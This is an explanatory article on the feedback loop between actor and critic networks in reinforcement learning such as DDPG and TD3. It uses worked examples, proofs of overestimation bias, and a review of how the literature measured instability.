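# The feedback loop between an actor and its learned critic in reinforcement learning

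## How an actor and a critic train each other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Actor-critic methods divide the work between two neural networks. The actor chooses an action based on the current situation, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation. The two networks train each other in a feedback loop. Training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's score, and the critic learns partly from its own scores of the actions the actor would take next. If the critic scores an action too highly, the actor shifts towards that action and the inflated score enters the critic's next training targets, so a small error can grow into a large one.

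### States, actions and returns

In the cart-pole task, a motor pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it upright, much like balancing a broom on an open palm. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the learner as a whole the agent and everything it acts on the environment. At each time step, the agent observes a *state* $s$, which consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. It then applies an *action* $a$, a single number that gives the force on the cart. The environment responds with a *reward* $r$, say 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, and a new state $s'$. A *policy* $\pi$ maps each state to an action.

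The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and the return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ if the pole never falls.

The *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. The action $a$ need not be the one that $\pi$ would choose, which is what makes the function useful: it gives the worth of pushing a little harder just this once and then carrying on as usual. Because the return after one step is itself a return, the function obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

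$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\,\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the environment. Because $Q^\pi$ is unknown in advance, the critic is a network $Q(s,a)$ that approximates it. The *Bellman residual* is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the network replaces $Q^\pi$.

### The two updates in DDPG

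Q-learning, an older method, has no actor. It computes the score of every available action and takes the highest. That works for a joystick with a few positions, but a force can take any value in a range, and searching the whole range at every step is too slow. Dividing the range into a few settings doesn't solve the problem, because a robot arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has $3^7 = 2187$ possible actions. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, therefore trained a second network to output a high-scoring action directly. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), is the standard setting for the loop. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* gives its central approximation as $\max_a Q(s,a) \approx Q(s,\pi(s))$.

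DDPG alternates between two updates, both computed on a batch of stored transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. For the critic it first forms a target,

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \pi'(s')),$$

and then adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the squared difference $(Q(s,a) - y)^2$. Here $Q'$ and $\pi'$ are slow-moving copies of the critic and the actor. Suppose the pole stays up for one step, so $r = 1$, and the copied critic scores the next state and action at 80. The target is then $1 + 0.99 \times 80 = 80.2$, and if the critic currently gives 75 for $(s,a)$, the update pulls that figure upwards. Only the 1 came from the environment. The other 79.2 came from the critic's own estimate, and training on such a target is *bootstrapping*.

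For the actor, with weights $\phi$, DDPG climbs the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\; \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s),$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $N$ the number of states in the batch. The formula is the chain rule in two pieces. The first factor is the slope of the critic's score with respect to the action, at the action the actor now outputs; if it is positive, the critic scores a slightly harder push more highly. The second factor translates that wish-list of changes in the action into changes in the actor's weights. The critic's weights stay fixed during this step. No reward appears in the formula at all: everything the actor learns about the task reaches it through the critic's slope.

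Three devices make the scheme workable. The *replay buffer* stores past transitions, up to a million in Lillicrap and colleagues' experiments. DDPG trains on random batches drawn from it, to reuse old experience and avoid long runs of near-identical steps. *Target networks* are the copies $Q'$ and $\pi'$. At each update, their weights move a small fraction of the way towards those of the trained networks (0.001 in the original work), so the target shifts more slowly than the critic. *Exploration noise* is a random amount that DDPG adds to the actor's output while gathering experience, because a deterministic actor would otherwise try only one action in each state.

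Two descendants of DDPG appear often in the literature. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, which is DDPG with two critics, less frequent actor updates and a little noise on the target action. TD3 uses the lower of the two critics' scores in the target. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains an actor that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and adds a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out. Most current implementations of SAC also use two critics, according to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

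### Old actions in the fit, new actions in the queries

Old transitions remain usable because the environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it. Algorithms that use this to learn about one policy from data that other policies collected are called *off-policy*. But a stored transition gives evidence about only one state-action pair, the state $s$ and the action $a$ that an earlier version of the actor chose there, with noise added. The updates also evaluate the critic at other state-action pairs.

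| Where the critic appears | State | Action | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's loss, $Q(s,a)$ | from the buffer | from the buffer | training moves it towards the target |
| Critic's target, $Q'(s',\pi'(s'))$ | from the buffer | from the target actor | it becomes part of the target |
| Actor's update, $Q(s,\pi(s))$ | from the buffer | from the current actor | the actor climbs its slope |

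In the first row alone, training pushes the score towards a target that includes an observed reward for that same action. In the other two rows, the score is whatever the network outputs for an action that may not appear in the data. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the mismatch is only in the actions, since every state in the table comes from the buffer.

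Such a gap can open in the cart-pole. An early actor lets the pole tip to fifteen degrees and pushes weakly, and those transitions go into the buffer. A later actor would push hard at the same tilt, but it no longer lets the pole tip that far, so the buffer contains no hard push at fifteen degrees. The critic's target for the old transitions nevertheless includes a score for that push. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) describes the general case, in which a buffer can cover both the old and new policies well and still lack the new policy's action in the old policy's state.

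Target networks do little to close this gap, because the target copy of the actor is far closer in age to the current actor than to most of the policies that filled the buffer. With DDPG's original settings and one update per step, the target actor lags the current one by about a thousand updates, while the average transition in a full buffer of a million is half a million steps old.

Voelcker and colleagues measured how much worse a critic is at the actor's actions than at stored ones, using a TD3 agent learning to make a simulated dog walk. They set aside 5 per cent of transitions as a validation set. At intervals, they reset the simulator to the states in that set, took the current policy's action in each and simulated what followed. The critic's loss was higher on the validation transitions than on the training ones, and higher still on the current policy's actions. This gap appeared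 even though the agent had two critics and a network design meant to prevent runaway values. However, the experiment covers only one task, and the loss measures the Bellman residual. A higher loss therefore shows that the critic is less consistent with the environment at the actor's actions, but not that its scores there are too high.

Wang, Sudun and colleagues (2025) encountered the same mismatch in *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Batch normalization rescales a network's internal signals by the mean and spread of the current batch. In a DDPG-based algorithm that learns from images, performance fell sharply when they computed those statistics on the actor's own actions during the actor's update. Adding one stored pair to the batch for every two of the actor's recovered most or all of the lost performance. The failure was in the normalization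 and not necessarily in the critic's underlying fit, but the repair worked by making the batch more like the buffer, which suggests that the two sets of actions differ considerably.

### Why choosing the highest score inflates it

Errors at untried actions matter more because maximization prevents the high ones and the low ones from cancelling. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's estimate of each is independently off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the other, so its average is 10.5. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) showed that for $n$ equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, the maximum exceeds the true value by $\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average.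 Five actions with errors of up to 0.3 give an excess of 0.2, which the discount factor reduces slightly when the maximum enters a target. The bias vanishes if one action is so much better than the rest that no error can change the ranking.

DDPG never computes a maximum over actions, so it is fair to ask whether the argument applies. It does, because the actor performs the maximization gradually, one gradient step at a time, and a bump in the critic's score attracts it whether the bump reflects real reward or error. (The exact formula does not carry over: a network's errors at neighbouring actions are similar, not independent.)

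Fujimoto and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small step. They compared the actor that results from following the critic's slope, $\pi_{\text{critic}}$, with the actor that would result from following the slope of the true value, $\pi_{\text{true}}$. On average over states,

$$Q(s,\pi_{\text{critic}}(s)) \;\ge\; Q(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s)) \;\ge\; Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s)) \;\ge\; Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{critic}}(s)).$$

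The first inequality holds because a small step along the critic's slope raises the critic's score at least as much as any other step of the same size. The last holds for the same reason, with the true value in place of the critic. The middle one assumes that the critic does not underestimate the ideal step on average. Under that assumption, the critic's score for the updated actor is at least as high as the true value. This need not hold if the critic is pessimistic enough, and TD3 makes use of this by taking the lower of two scores. The overestimate from any single step may be tiny, but it can compound through bootstrapping.

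### Online and offline training

In *online* training, the agent keeps acting while it learns and adds new transitions to the buffer. DDPG, TD3 and SAC usually run this way, but they are also off-policy because most of each batch is old data. In *offline* training, the agent learns from a fixed dataset collected beforehand, perhaps from logged driving or an existing controller, and does not act until training is over. Switching to offline training requires little change to the code. Levine and colleagues note that a generic actor-critic algorithm becomes offline if the user fills the buffer beforehand and sets the number of collection steps to zero.

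Offline training changes the loop a great deal. An online agent whose critic overestimates a hard shove will sooner or later try the shove, watch the pole fall and store the result, which gives the critic a transition that contradicts its score. An offline agent never tries the shove. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the actor can move towards actions missing from the dataset because the critic scores them too highly. Nothing in the fixed data directly contradicts those scores. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) still calls the difficulty of valuing such unobserved actions the key challenge of offline learning. Much of the clearest evidence about the loop therefore comes from offline experiments, and it does not automatically apply to an agent that can test its critic's scores by acting.

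## How the loop turns a small critic error into a large one

The loop is a cycle of four steps:

1. The critic overrates an action for which the buffer holds little or no data.
2. The actor climbs the critic's slope and moves towards that action.
3. The critic's targets contain its score of the actor's next action, so they now include the inflated score.
4. Training towards those targets raises the critic's estimates at stored transitions. Because all estimates share the same weights, it can also raise the estimate at the action to which the actor has moved.

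The cycle then starts again with a larger error. This idea is about as old as DDPG. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) warned that errors in the critic can create "destructive feedback" and make the actor, the critic or both diverge. But each step follows from the last only under certain conditions, which determine whether an error grows or dies out.

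### What each step needs

The cycle requires an overestimate from the critic. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) uses the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates at state-action pairs that the data do not cover. One cause is a lack of similar data. Another is that training weights each transition by how common it is in the buffer, not by how often the current policy would encounter it, so the critic can fit poorly at the pairs that policy would encounter often. These errors are not inherently high or low, but the actor maximizes the critic's estimates, so it selects actions whose values are overestimated.

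The actor moves towards an overrated action only if the critic's score slopes up towards it from the actor's current action. If the critic overrates every action in a state by 5, the slope is unchanged and the error doesn't move the actor. A small gradient step also won't take the actor to an overrated action on the other side of a dip in the score. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) points out that ordinary critic training fits values and produces the slopes only as a by-product, so the slopes may be wrong. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) illustrates the problem with a DDPG critic in a toy task with discrete rewards, where the learned score surface can be inaccurate and its slopes unreliable.

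Hausknecht and Stone trained an agent to play simulated football, which required it to output, among other numbers, a kick power between 0 and 100. Within a few hundred updates, such outputs routinely left their permitted ranges, and with further training they moved towards enormous values because the critic's slope kept pointing outwards. No data can exist for a kick of power 5,000, so the critic's slope there was entirely extrapolated.

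How far the actor moves also depends on how much weight the algorithm gives the critic. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) analyses policies formed by multiplying each action's probability under a pretrained policy by $e^{\beta Q}$, so a larger $\beta$ gives the critic more weight. If the critic's scores are off by at most $\varepsilon$, the bound on the distance between the resulting policy and the one a perfect critic would give grows exponentially in $\beta\varepsilon$. This is a worst-case bound, and it is uninformative once $\beta\varepsilon$ is large, because the distance between two probability distributions cannot exceed 1. Lowering $\beta$ tightens the bound, but the policy then learns little from the critic even where the critic is right.

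*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured the actor's drift directly. It trained three policies offline from the same initial weights. The first only imitated the actions in the dataset, the second imitated them with extra weight on those the critic preferred, and the third maximised the critic's score with a penalty for leaving the data. The paper then defined a region around the first policy meant to contain 95 per cent of that policy's actions. The share of actions outside this region was 6.8 per cent for the first policy, 31.3 per cent for the second and 16.8 per cent for the third. The critics also tended to favour the actions outside the region. This is good evidence that actors drift towards actions the critic favours, even with a penalty, but the paper did not measure how wrong the critics were about those actions.

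The inflated score can enter a target only if the buffer contains transitions to states where the actor now chooses the overrated action, and the target networks have caught up with the current actor and critic. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021) derives an upper bound on the critic's error that includes the change in the targets from one policy to the next. That part of the bound shrinks as consecutive policies become more similar.

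Once in the target, the error travels. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write the rule for repeated Q-learning updates as

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\zeta_k$ is the size of the critic's total error after $k$ updates, and $\delta_k$ is the fresh error from fitting the latest target imperfectly. Each update shrinks the old error at the next state by the factor $\gamma$ and adds the fresh error. Kumar and colleagues mapped the accumulated error in a small grid world. The goal was in the bottom-left corner, but the policy that collected the data usually went to the bottom right. With ordinary updates, large errors spread from state-action pairs with little data to those with plenty. An action's estimate can therefore still be wrong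 despite plentiful data if its target uses a next action that has none.

The cycle closes only if raising the estimate at a stored pair also raises it at the actor's action. In a table with a separate entry for each pair, that never happens, and an entry with no data keeps its initial value for ever. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, show that a network behaves differently. To a first approximation, one update changes the estimate at any pair $(\bar s,\bar a)$ by

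$$\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{buffer}}\left[\,k(\bar s,\bar a,s,a)\,\big(\text{target}(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $k$ measures how much the two pairs share weights. (Formally, $k$ is the inner product of the gradients of $Q$ at the two pairs.) For a pair with no data of its own, this borrowed change is the only change it ever gets. Achiam and colleagues describe the outcome when the borrowing is strong: a slight upward bias at the missing pairs makes the targets optimistic, which raises the missing pairs again. If the borrowing is weak, the missing pairs stay near their initial values, and the estimates that depend on them are wrong but need not diverge.

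### A worked example with one state

A made-up problem with a single state can show the whole cycle. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) used a similar set-up, with one state and a one-dimensional action, because the true values can be computed there.

Suppose actions lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the buffer contains only the action 0.5, which has a reward of 0.1. Action 1 has a reward of $-1$ but has never been tried. The critic has a single weight $\theta$ and estimates the value of action $a$ as $Q(a) = 2\theta a$, so its estimate for the stored action is $Q(0.5) = \theta$. There are no target networks.

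The actor starts at 0.5, with $\theta = 1$. Always choosing 0.5 earns $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, so the critic gives the exact value of both the policy and the only action in the data. But it scores action 1 at 2, while taking action 1 once and then returning to 0.5 is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 1 = -0.1$.

Each round updates the actor first. The critic's slope is $2\theta$, so with an actor step of 0.05 the action rises by $0.1\theta$, up to the limit of 1. The critic then computes its target for the stored action, $0.1 + 0.9 \times Q(\text{actor's action})$, and its step of 0.1 moves $\theta$ a tenth of the way towards that target. In the first round the actor goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the target becomes $0.1 + 0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.18$, and $\theta$ rises to 1.018.

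| Round | Actor's action | Target for action 0.5 | New $\theta$ | Critic's score of the actor's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.180 | 1.018 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.702 | 1.386 | 1.055 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 0.807 | 1.633 | 1.113 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.919 | 1.940 | 1.195 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 2.252 | 1.301 | 2.60 |

After five rounds the actor always chooses action 1. The true value of that action is now $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$, but the critic scores it at 2.60. The overestimation at action 1 has grown from 2.1 to 12.6. Only 0.6 of that increase comes from a higher score, and the other 9.9 comes from a lower true value, because the actor no longer returns to the harmless action 0.5 after taking action 1. A plot of the critic's scores alone would show a fairly gentle rise, even though the policy went from acceptable to terrible.

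The later growth is all in the critic. With the actor at action $a$, one critic update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \left[\,1 + 0.1\,(1.8a - 1)\,\right]\theta + 0.01.$$

Applying this update to two critics with slightly different weights multiplies the gap between them by the bracket. If the bracket is below 1, the update is a contraction, and repeating it brings both critics to the same weights. If it is above 1, the update is an expansion and the gap widens. The boundary is at $1.8a = 1$, or an action of about 0.556.

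With the actor at 0.5, the bracket is 0.99 and $\theta$ returns to 1 after any disturbance. With the actor at 0.55, the update still contracts, but the weight would settle at 10. Above 0.556 the weight has no stable value, and the actor passes that threshold in the first round. Once the actor reaches 1, the bracket is 1.08 and $\theta + 0.125$ grows by 8 per cent a round, even if the actor stops moving. It doubles about every nine rounds, and after a hundred rounds the critic scores action 1 at roughly 4,270. This growth is called *self-excitation*. Raising the estimate at the stored action by 1 raises its target by 1.8, so the gap between them widens as the estimate rises.

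A slower actor would only take longer to reach the same place, because the critic's slope is positive everywhere. Trying action 1 even once might help, since it would give the critic a reward of $-1$ to fit. The example includes no such try, so it illustrates offline training.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) discusses a 1997 example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which all rewards are zero and one weight $w$ gives two states the values $w$ and $2w$. Training only on the transition from the first state to the second changes $w$ in proportion to $(2\gamma - 1)w$, so for any discount factor above one half the weight moves further and further from its correct value of zero. With the actor at 1, the one-state critic changes in the same way, in proportion to $(2\gamma - 1)\theta$ plus the reward. The 2 is built into the older example,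 but in the one-state example the ratio between the two scores starts at 1, where training is stable, and the actor raises it to 2 by climbing the critic's slope.

A critic with one weight is an extreme simplification. van Hasselt and colleagues found that one extra weight, suitably placed, makes the older example converge after an initial surge. But extra weights do not always prevent divergence. Adding a trainable constant to the one-state critic, so that $Q(a) = 2\theta a + b$, only slows the final growth from 8 to 7 per cent a round. Target networks delay the divergence in the older example but do not prevent it.

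### Why an actor's step tends to land on an overestimate

The example assumes the critic's initial error. The small-step proof by Fujimoto and colleagues is more general, but its premises limit where it applies. As before, $\pi_{\text{critic}}$ is the actor after a step along the critic's gradient, and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the actor after a step along the true gradient. The proof rescales both gradients so that both steps have length $\alpha$. $S$ is the critic's average score of the actions an updated actor chooses, and $T$ is the average true value $Q^\pi$ of those actions, where $\pi$ is the actor before the update.

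Each gradient is the direction of steepest ascent for its own quantity. If $\alpha$ is below two thresholds, one for each quantity, then (with the numbering of the original)

$$S(\pi_{\text{critic}}) \ge S(\pi_{\text{true}}) \tag{5}$$

and

$$T(\pi_{\text{true}}) \ge T(\pi_{\text{critic}}). \tag{6}$$

Neither inequality compares the critic with the truth: (5) is entirely about the critic's scores and (6) entirely about true values. Something has to join them, and the link is an assumption, namely that the critic does not on average underestimate the actor that the true gradient would produce:

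$$S(\pi_{\text{true}}) \ge T(\pi_{\text{true}}).$$

Chaining the three gives the conclusion for any step below both thresholds:

$$S(\pi_{\text{critic}}) \ge T(\pi_{\text{critic}}). \tag{7}$$

The theorem depends on the linking assumption, as the one-state example shows. Suppose that the reward falls in a straight line from 0.1 at action 0.5 to $-1$ at action 1, and continues on the same line below 0.5. The critic's gradient moves the actor up to 0.6, while a true-gradient step of the same length would move it down to 0.4. If we now subtract 1 from all the critic's scores, no slope changes, so the actor still goes to 0.6, and (5) and (6) still hold. But the critic's score for action 0.6 is now 0.2, which is below the true value of $-0.12 + 0.9 = 0.78$. A critic that underestimates values can therefore fall outside the theorem and still move its actor in the wrong direction.

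The assumption is sufficient but not necessary for the conclusion. With the original scores, the assumption fails because the critic scores action 0.4 at 0.8, below its true value of 1.22. The conclusion still holds because the critic scores action 0.6 at 1.2, above its true value of 0.78.

The assumption can fail in TD3 because of how the algorithm is designed. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the small-step argument to TD3's two critics. TD3 trains the actor to maximize only the first critic's score, so after a small step that score is at least as high as the second critic's. Since the target uses the lower of the two, the paper concludes that TD3 tends to underestimate values, and more so when rewards vary a lot.

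The equal step lengths are also a simplification. When the gradients are not rescaled to equal length, Fujimoto and colleagues need the stronger condition that the critic equals the true value on average, both for the current actor and for actors a short way along the true gradient. Their DDPG implementation does not exactly satisfy either version because it uses Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

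Even where all the premises hold, (7) covers only a single step of unspecified small size. It allows the overestimate to be zero and gives no rate at which one would grow. $Q^\pi$ is the value of taking the new action once and then following the old policy, so (7) does not compare the critic with what the new actor would actually earn. The proof also does not involve the critic's training target, so it supports the actor's half of the loop and leaves the critic's half open. Separately from the theorem, Fujimoto and colleagues argued informally that the small bias could build up over many updates and that a feedback loop would reinforce bad actions. They supported this argument by measuring overestimation in DDPG on two simulated robots.

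### How residuals add up along the policy's path

The size of a critic's error can be worked out exactly from its Bellman residuals. Write $\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the error and

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

for the residual. The true value obeys the Bellman equation with no residual. Subtracting that equation from the definition of $\varepsilon$ cancels the reward and leaves

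$$\Delta(s,a) = \varepsilon(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',\pi(s'))\right].$$

The error here is the residual here plus the discounted error at the next step. That next error splits in the same way, and so on along the path that the policy takes:

$$\Delta(s_0,a_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_0 + \gamma\varepsilon_1 + \gamma^2\varepsilon_2 + \dots\right].$$

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, prove this in an equivalent form: the error is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average residual along the path, with nearer steps weighted more. (The 2018 paper has the same identity with the sign of the residual reversed.)

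A residual of 0.1 at every step with $\gamma = 0.99$ therefore gives an error of $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. In the cart-pole task, where each step gives a reward of 1 and the best possible return is 100, a residual of a tenth of one step's reward makes the critic's estimate wrong by a tenth of the maximum return.

The signs of the critic's errors matter as much as their sizes. The 2022 paper compares a critic that is 100 too high everywhere with one that is off by $+1$ or $-1$ at random. At $\gamma = 0.99$, both have residuals of about 1 in size, but the constant residuals add up along the path while the random ones largely cancel. This is why it matters that the actor seeks out errors in one direction. *Warm-Start Actor-Critic* (Wang, Lin and Zhang, 2023) reaches a related conclusion for actors that begin from a good pretrained policy. If the approximation errors have a consistent bias that is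 not negligible, the gap to the best policy stays above zero however good the start.

The sum also runs over the policy's path, but training computes residuals only for transitions in the buffer. Suppose all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero, and the data contain one transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$. A critic that gives $s_0$ the value $C$ and $s_1$ the value $C/\gamma$ has a residual of zero on that transition, because $C - \gamma \times C/\gamma = 0$. Its error at $s_0$ is still $C$, which can be any number. The nonzero residual that accounts for this error is at $s_1$, and training misses it because the data contain no transition from that state.

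In the one-state example, the residual on the data even has the wrong sign. After five rounds, the residual at the stored action 0.5 is $1.30 - 2.44 = -1.14$, so training raises the estimate as if it were too low. But the actor is now at action 1, and taking 0.5 once and action 1 from then on is worth $0.1 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8.9$, so the estimate of 1.30 is 10.2 too high. The residual at the untried action 1 is $+1.26$. Because the policy repeats that action forever, the error there is $1.26/(1-0.9) = 12.6$, as before.

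By the identity, the error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest residual, a factor of 10 in the example and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Bootstrapping along a path therefore cannot make the error grow without limit unless the residuals also grow, as they do in the example. The residual at action 1 is $1 + 0.2\theta$, so every update that raises $\theta$ toward the target also increases the residual that the next target will pass on.

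## How DDPG-style training fails in practice

In the one-state example, simple arithmetic gives the true values. For a simulated robot, researchers have to estimate them by running the policy through many episodes, and most reports of DDPG's failures omit this step. They describe falling returns, results that changed with the settings, or an actor that stopped improving. The loop can cause all of these, but so can other faults. Evidence for the loop has to show that the critic's scores are too high at the actions the actor now chooses, and that the excess depends on the actor's movement.

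### The early record, 2015 to 2019

Lillicrap and colleagues, who introduced DDPG, found that applying Q-learning updates directly to neural networks was unstable in many environments, and that learning was very poor in many of their tasks without target networks. They needed these slowly updated copies of both the actor and the critic to train the critic consistently without divergence, though they accepted that the copies might slow learning. According to OpenAI's guide to DDPG, training is unstable because the target depends on the same weights that are being trained. This dependence comes from bootstrapping and would exist even if the actor stayed fixed.

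With both copies in place, DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks using the same settings. In the racing game Torcs, however, some runs learned to complete a circuit while others learned nothing sensible. Lillicrap and colleagues also compared the trained critic's estimates with the returns the agent earned in test episodes. The estimates were accurate and had no systematic bias on simple tasks. They were worse on harder tasks, though DDPG still learned good policies. The actor uses only the critic's slope, so it can improve even when the critic's value estimates are wrong.

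*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) compared DDPG with seven other algorithms, most of which collect a new batch of episodes before each policy update. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, DDPG had the highest return averaged over all of training, at 2,149, compared with 1,914 for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. But the standard deviation across five runs was 703 for DDPG and 120 for TRPO. On the one-legged hopper, DDPG averaged only 267, compared with 1,183 for TRPO. DDPG's policy could also get much worse during training. The comparison slightly disadvantaged DDPG, which ran with its published settings while most of its competitors had theirs tuned.

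In the same benchmark, DDPG was unusually sensitive to the scale of the reward, and all of its rewards were multiplied by 0.1 because this seemed to make it more stable. This shrinks every true value by the same factor, so it doesn't change which policy is best. But smaller rewards mean smaller slopes in the critic, which may slow the actor and so weaken the loop for a while. They also change how well the critic fits its targets, an effect that doesn't involve the actor.

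Henderson, Islam and colleagues examined the reward scale more closely in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). On the half-cheetah, DDPG failed to learn when they multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01. The effect of reward scale varied between tasks and with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already shown that the size and layout of the actor network could change DDPG's results considerably. Henderson and colleagues also ran three public implementations of DDPG with the same settings. With hidden layers of 400 and 300 units in the actor, the final returns on the half-cheetah were 5,579, 2,845 and 850. A sixfold gap between programs that are meant to be the same algorithm is a reason for caution about every DDPG result of the period, but these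 returns don't identify the mechanism.

Henderson and colleagues proposed an explanation for one pattern in DDPG's results that doesn't depend on the feedback loop between actor and critic. In their tests DDPG was the best of four algorithms on the half-cheetah, with a mean return of 5,037. On the hopper it was the worst, with a mean of 1,632 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 607 to 2,370, while TRPO reached 2,965 with an interval barely 200 wide. A hopper falls over easily, so exploration noise can end an episode abruptly. Henderson and colleagues argued that so many failed attempts make it hard for the critic to learn proper values. The agent then settles for staying upright until the time limit, which earns a survival bonus. On this account the trouble begins with noise in the data, so an actor that followed the critic's gradient only in small steps would suffer from it too.

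*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced SAC, came closer to describing the loop when it attributed DDPG's brittleness to the interplay between the deterministic actor and the critic. In its experiments, DDPG made no progress on a four-legged ant or on either of two humanoids. The paper also compared SAC with a deterministic variant that closely resembled DDPG, on a humanoid with a 21-dimensional action. Across five runs, the variant's returns varied far more than SAC's. This is limited evidence for the loop, because the variant kept SAC's two critics, which are meant to reduce overestimation. They may not have been enough to prevent it, or the variant may have been unstable for another reason, and comparing returns cannot show which.

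*Ctrl-Z* (2019) tested how sensitive DDPG and TD3 are to their settings by randomly changing all of them to between 50 and 150 per cent of their original values. DDPG was more prone to instability than TD3 and had more difficulty recovering from it. Monitoring the policy and going back to the best earlier version helped DDPG the most and made little difference to TD3. DDPG's runs must therefore have reached better policies than they ended with, as one would expect if the actor had followed a critic error away from a good policy. However, TD3 differs from DDPG in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overestimation.

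### Inflated values in DDPG

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the overestimation while DDPG learned to control two simulated robots, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, over a million time steps. They periodically averaged the critic's value estimates over 10,000 states. To estimate the true value, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes from states drawn from the replay buffer and averaged the discounted returns. The critic's estimates were clearly higher than the true values on both robots. They plotted the results as curves but did not give figures for the size of the gap.

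This does not contradict the unbiased estimates that Lillicrap and colleagues found, since those came from simple tasks and from critics that had finished training. Exploration noise, Henderson and colleagues' explanation for the hopper, may well make its values hard to learn, but noise alone doesn't explain why the errors are mostly upwards. An actor that follows the critic's gradient towards higher estimated values does explain this. The two accounts are compatible, because noisy data could cause the errors from which the actor then selects the high ones.

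An average over 10,000 states does not show which actions the critic misjudged or whether the buffer lacked data for them. It also does not show what caused the overestimation, since a critic might overrate a policy for reasons unrelated to the actor's choices. Fujimoto and colleagues made two further measurements that provide evidence about the cause. Both use an old method for removing the bias of a maximum, in which one estimate selects the action and a different estimate scores it, so that an error that leads to an action being selected does not also inflate its score.

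One variant of DDPG used the current actor to choose the next action and the target critic to score it. It overestimated values about as much as ordinary DDPG. Because the actor changes slowly, the current and target networks were too similar for one to correct the other's errors.

The other version had two actors and two critics. Each actor climbed the slope of its own critic, but the other critic scored its actions in the targets:

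$$y_1 = r + \gamma\, Q'_2(s', \pi_1(s')), \qquad y_2 = r + \gamma\, Q'_1(s', \pi_2(s')).$$

Suppose critic 1 overrates a hard push by 20 and actor 1 moves towards it. In DDPG, the next target would include the extra 20. The two-critic version instead uses critic 2's value for the same push, so if critic 2 doesn't have the same error, the extra 20 stays out of the target. This version reduced overestimation but did not eliminate it. The critics learned from the same buffer and were used in each other's targets, so they were not fully independent and could share errors.

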